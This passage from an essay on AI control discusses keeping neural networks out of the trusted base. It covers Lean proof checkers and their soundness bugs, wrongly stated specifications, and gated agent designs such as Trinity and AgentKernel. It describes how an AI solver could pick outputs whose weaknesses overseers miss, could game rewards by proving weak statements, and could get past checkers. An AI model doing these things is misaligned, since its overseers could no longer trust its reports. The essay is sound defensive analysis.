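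Developers can combine several weak checkers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) warns that the worst checkers can degrade a simple average, so developers need to know how much to rely on each. They could also use the arrangement studied in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), in which a weak checker scores each answer, and the score determines whether the answer is accepted, rejected or sent for a stronger check. A translator could send a puzzling timetable to a simulator or a human engineer. The arrangement works only if the translator's scores reflect which cases it can't judge reliably. A design with a misleading explanation may get a high score and never reach the engineer.

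How much this matters depends on what the translator has to report. It can copy the number of trains an hour without understanding the network, and a censor can compare that number with the simulator's. But suppose the planners ask why route 14 skips the market. The true reason is that stopping there would make buses miss connections at three other stations, which the solver found by comparing thousands of timetables. A translator that can't follow this could report that it can't explain the choice, make up a plausible reason, or repeat the solver's. If it repeats the solver's reason without checking it, the solver is in effect communicating with the planners, which the design was meant to prevent.

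A kernel avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need to understand the programs it constrains. When one program sends another a message, seL4 checks that the sender has permission and delivers the data, regardless of its content. A cleverer program doesn't make that check any harder, so 8,700 lines of code are enough to confine programs of any size. But a check this simple can still allow harm. In Hardy's case, the operating system applied its rule correctly and the company still lost its billing records.

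The translator's job, by contrast, gets harder as the solver improves. A translator that can explain this year's designs may be unable to explain next year's, and developers would then have to strengthen it or accept worse explanations. They could keep it weak permanently by having it only copy the simulator's figures into a template, but then the planners couldn't ask it about route 14.

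## Designs that leave the neural networks untrusted

Unlike a translator, a program that only checks the solver's output against fixed rules doesn't have to become more capable as the solver does. Engineers who rely on such a checker can leave every neural network outside the trusted computing base. Mathematicians already use checkers of this kind, and in 2026 they used them to check AI-written proofs far too long for anyone to read.

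### Accepting a proof from anyone

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The check is equally reliable whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a program that usually gives wrong answers.

Formal proofs extend this to most of mathematics. In Lean, the proof software mathematicians use most widely, a statement is a type, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The proof checker works out the object's type and checks whether it matches the statement. If someone supplies a proof of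 C where the function needs a proof of A, the types don't match and the checker rejects the whole proof.

People rarely write these objects by hand. Instead, a person or an AI gives short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an expression, and a large body of software turns the commands into a complete proof. None of that software has to be trusted. Peano Lab's university notes, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, contrast this with an older design in which programs can create a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions. Both designs keep the search for proofs outside the trusted base, but Lean's produces a certificate that people can verify on another machine, using a checker written by somebody else.

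According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, thinks mathematicians value Lean most because it lets them work with people they have never met. If the checker accepts a contribution, mathematicians don't need to know the reputation of the person or AI that made it.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of such work on October 6, 2026. The release contained 722 papers, and about 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean code helps prevent such errors, because all three papers would lack it about 17% of the time (0.55³) even if it made no difference.

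Anthropic has produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. At 150 lines an hour, the pace assumed earlier for an auditor of seL4, reading it once would take more than 40 years of full-time work. The Xena post describes an attempt to check the proof on an ordinary machine, which ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores. It was run in isolation because AI-generated code could in theory delete files while the computer processes it.

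### How far the checker deserves trust

Lean's developers call the official checker its kernel, and like an operating system's kernel, it should be small. In the forum thread *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025), a user asked how much code people have to trust. The answer was about 20,000 lines for the official checker and 6,000 to 8,000 for independent ones, though van Doorn warned that some of this might be wrong. If the figures are roughly right, the independent checkers are about the size of seL4, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 2,000 times as long as the program that can check it.

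A small checker can still have flaws. In July 2026 a researcher published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both the official checker and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the official checker failed to examine one part of a definition. Nanoda did examine that part but had an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed the bug a week earlier, but the researcher had used the older version.

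Some people suggested preventing the software that builds proofs from producing the faulty definition. De Moura rejected this because that software is untrusted by design. An attacker could bypass it by writing the proof files directly, so the checker itself has to catch bad definitions. Developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report.

The episode divided experts on the value of second checkers. Paulson (2026), who favors the older design, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. He compared storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found more mistakes in the official checker and that nanoda had caught all of them. Second checkers therefore do help,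 though someone who can study both checkers may find a false proof that both accept.

A proof about the checker would give more assurance than a second opinion. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the checker and the proof, under close human supervision. Nobody has to trust Claude for this, because the official checker accepted the proof. Con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, and it executes fewer instructions than the official checker.

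Users still have to trust that a standard form of set theory is consistent, because the proof assumes it, and that no bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche makes it accept a false theorem. To guard against such bugs, the developers used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. To get past both versions, a false theorem would have to trigger flaws in two unrelated compilers or their supporting software.

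Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians turned to con-leche when they rushed to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. But The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat any unreviewed AI-generated proof as possibly malicious. That is the right assumption for an untrusted component, and it takes little effort when checking is automatic.

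Developers can also compare checkers. Lean Kernel Arena runs 36 of them on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. The official checker rejects all 97 invalid proofs, while one written in Fortran accepts six of them. People would have to agree on which reports are manipulative before they could build a similar collection for the translator.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

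A checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but people have to make sure that the statement is the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, concerns positive whole numbers. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as meaningful. The mistake would become apparent when every attempt to prove the statement failed.

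Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose the writer excludes zero but accidentally adds the condition that *a* is less than *a*. No number satisfies this, so the statement is trivially true because it covers no cases. An AI could prove it in one line, and every checker would correctly accept the proof. The mistake makes the prover's job easier instead of blocking it, as a false statement would. If a system can choose its statements, training that rewards accepted proofs therefore gives it an incentive to choose ones that are too weak.

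Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has a tool that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A separate checker verifies every step of the proof but can't verify the translation. The planners would be in the same position if the translator wrote the specification for their transit network.

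The October release gives a rough idea of how often checked code and a paper's claims differ. According to Xena, 290 theorems have Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The 13% isn't an error rate for translation, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results. Some of the code proves only intermediate steps, apparently because OpenAI published before finishing. To check the other 87% for translation errors, people would have to compare each statement with the paper, and by mid-November nobody had done so systematically. The post's author had no reason to expect failures.

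A mathematician who knows Lean can usually make the comparison quickly, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. That is longer than the C code of seL4, even though it contains no proof.

Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement. At 150 lines an hour, an expert could read them in a week, but the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a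 wrong definition would probably have made it false. That is reasonable evidence for a theorem that gives a complete list, but it would be poor evidence for a safety rule, because a careless definition can easily weaken the rule without making it false.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They expect that a poorly done effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. If a library contains definitions that nobody has checked, every later statement that uses them is also in doubt.

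Mathematics is also the easiest case, because mathematicians already agree on what a prime number is and experts have checked Mathlib's definitions. The planners have no such library for terms like "cut off" or "accessible". A translator could write that passengers must be able to leave any station within six minutes, and define a passenger as somebody who walks at 1.5 metres a second and carries nothing. A checker could then prove that the design meets the rule, even though people with heavy shopping would need more than six minutes to leave.

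### Taking the middle out of the trusted base

Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of definitions that people have to check by proving more, since a proof of a whole system leaves people to trust only the specifications at its two ends. The essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* illustrates this with a program that tries to read the 101st element of a 100-element list. The programmers assume that the computer will return some harmless default value. The compiler's developers, whose software translates the program for the machine, assume that no program ever reads past the end of a list, so they allow the compiler to do anything in that case. It might even remove a safety check elsewhere in the program.

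Each team can prove its own part correct under its own assumption, and the complete system can still fail. If the teams have to join their proofs into one, they will discover the disagreement when they can't complete the joint proof, because the program's proof relies on a guarantee about the 101st element that the compiler's proof doesn't provide. If the joint proof succeeds, an auditor doesn't have to read the middle specifications. This can save a lot of work, because a programming language's definition may fill a book while a small program's specification fills a page.

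Engineers have done this for simple devices. The essay's author worked on a lightbulb controlled over the internet, for which a single proof covers all the digital parts, from the software to the processor. A later project's proof covered only software, including the cryptography, for a garage door that opens only for the holder of a secret key.

A human model could also stay outside the trusted base, as a middle layer like the compiler's assumptions, provided that the top-level specification doesn't mention people. In the transit case, the specification might require the new timetable to give an average journey of 34 minutes or less for the trips in the city's records. The solver could use any theory of passengers to find a timetable. A simple program could then compute the average, so a bad theory would at worst produce a timetable that fails the check.

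This works as long as the specification concerns the recorded trips. But the planners care about future trips, and passengers may travel differently once the network changes. A proof that real journeys will take 34 minutes therefore has to assume how passengers will respond. The lightbulb proof rests on a specification of digital hardware, which engineers designed to behave predictably, but the transit proof would have to rest on a description of people, which would put the human model back in the trusted base. The essay concedes that existing proofs assume perfect knowledge of whatever lies beneath the system, while AI agents in the real world will have to deal with uncertainty.

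Worthwhile goals are also hard to state without mentioning people. Some can be, such as proving a theorem or designing a bridge that carries a given load. But the load matters because people will cross the bridge, and an engineer who specifies only the load has left out whether anyone can bear the noise. The engineer can add a noise limit, but a solver will tend to exploit whatever is still missing, as with the stairs in the old quarter. Narrow goals do seem to be enough for a lot of valuable engineering, but relying on them restricts the approach to work in which people can state nearly everything they want in advance.

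Removing the human model from the trusted base also does less than the translator proposal intends. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about what a system with a human model might do with it. With a proof that the timetable meets its specification, the planners needn't rely on the model for that one result. But the model is still there, and a solver that has it can use it to choose the passing timetable whose weaknesses the planners are least likely to notice.

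### Agents that can only propose actions

Software agents rarely produce anything that a proof checker could accept. They read documents, send messages and change files, so a checker has to judge actions instead of proofs. The design in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, called Trinity, does this with a fixed list of permitted kinds of action. Suppose the planners ask an agent to summarise a consultant's report and email the summary to their committee:

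1. The system labels the report as untrusted, because it came from outside.
2. A language model with few privileges reads the report. It can propose an action, such as an email with a stated recipient, subject and text, but it can't carry one out.
3. An ordinary program, the gate, looks up who made the request, which labels the data carries and what the policy permits. It then allows or denies the action.
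4. If the gate allows the email, another trusted program turns the proposal into a real command and sends it.

The gate computes a function σ that takes an action, its details and the circumstances and returns "allow" or "deny". If σ works correctly and nothing can bypass it, no sequence of outputs from the language model can make the system perform an unlisted action or one that σ denies. This guarantee has the same form as Rushby's for safety kernels. A persuasive argument in the consultant's report may change the language model's outputs but does not affect σ.

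Labels also control where information can go. Trinity ranks data as untrusted, internal or confidential, and confidential data can't flow into a public message unless someone explicitly declassifies it. The military kernels that Rushby criticised enforced much the same rule and faced a similar difficulty. If the committee's email needs one figure from a confidential budget, some component has to decide whether to release it, and that component becomes as important as the gate. Trinity at least requires the system to log each release so that people can review it.

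The trusted base has five parts: a program that reads proposals, the policy engine, the software that assigns and checks labels, the programs that carry out approved actions, and the log. None contains a language model. The paper reports no results, but it sets targets for a working version, including no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a drop of less than 10% in completed tasks. The restricted agents that Jacob and colleagues tested would have met the target for completed tasks on shopping and scheduling but missed it by a wide margin on fixing bugs. Trinity's rules differ, so its losses could be smaller or larger.

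A gate that approves an action may be unable to predict what the software carrying it out will do. A tool that converts documents, for instance, might start a second program that opens other files. Before a tool starts, *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works out which requests the tool is allowed to make to the operating system and installs that list inside the Linux kernel. The list also applies to any program that the tool starts. AgentKernel is stricter than Trinity in this respect because it checks what the tool actually does as well as what the agent proposed.

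But the operating system can't determine why a tool is writing to a file. The request looks the same whether the agent reasoned well or relied on a false note in its memory. AgentKernel therefore also uses two language-model classifiers. One checks whether incoming text is safe for the agent to read, and the other helps decide whether to allow an action.

| | Trinity | AgentKernel |
|---|---|---|
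| The agent's own language model | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Trusted parts | Five ordinary programs | A registry of agents' identities, a local kernel, three connecting programs, controls inside Linux, cryptography and two language-model classifiers |
| Basis for allowing an action | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and a classifier's judgment |
| Evidence so far | Targets without results | No full tests or machine-checked proofs yet |

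Zou and colleagues first list the trusted base without the classifiers, but they include them when discussing the design's limitations. They acknowledge that the base is large, that nobody has yet measured how well the classifiers withstand attack in this role, and that a failure in one could spread to other parts of the system. Including the classifiers makes the trusted base probabilistic again. Zou and colleagues ask whether the fixed checks could become expressive enough to replace the second classifier.

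A program can probably enforce some rules without a neural network, such as which files a tool may open or which address may receive an email. But if the rule is that an agent must not act on misleading text, at present only a person or a neural network can judge whether the text is misleading. Trinity keeps its trusted base free of neural networks by not enforcing such rules. This is the better choice for protecting files and payments, since a failure there is easy to define and the fixed rules catch it every time. AgentKernel's classifiers may still be useful for stopping some bad actions that fixed rules would let through, as long as the fixed rules don't depend on the classifiers.

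Both designs also need people to write the policy, and a mistake in the policy is like a mistake in a theorem's statement. If the policy lets the agent email anyone in the city government, the gate will correctly allow an email to the wrong department. Zou and colleagues say they haven't addressed who should write an agent's permissions or how to settle conflicts between organisations. Trinity starts with cautious rules and revises them after tests, but the tests catch only the mistakes that testers think to look for.

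### Words that pass every check

These designs can protect a file from deletion, keep a confidential budget out of a public message and stop a false theorem from entering a library, but they can't control how a permitted message affects its reader. The Trinity paper says explicitly that a user with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones, and it doesn't claim to make free text safe. Its labels record where the information in a message came from and who may receive it.

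The translator's report to the planners would easily pass the checks, because the planners are the right recipients, the figures come from permitted sources and match the simulator's, and the translator is meant to send the report. The checks would not reveal whether the translator chose a true sentence because it would win approval.

Even in mathematics, a reader can believe more than the checker has confirmed. One paper in OpenAI's October release presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. According to Xena, the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result that falls short of the conjecture. Someone who hears only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily conclude that Lean has checked the conjecture. Running the code through all 36 checkers wouldn't correct this mistake, because the reader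 is wrong about which theorem the code proves.
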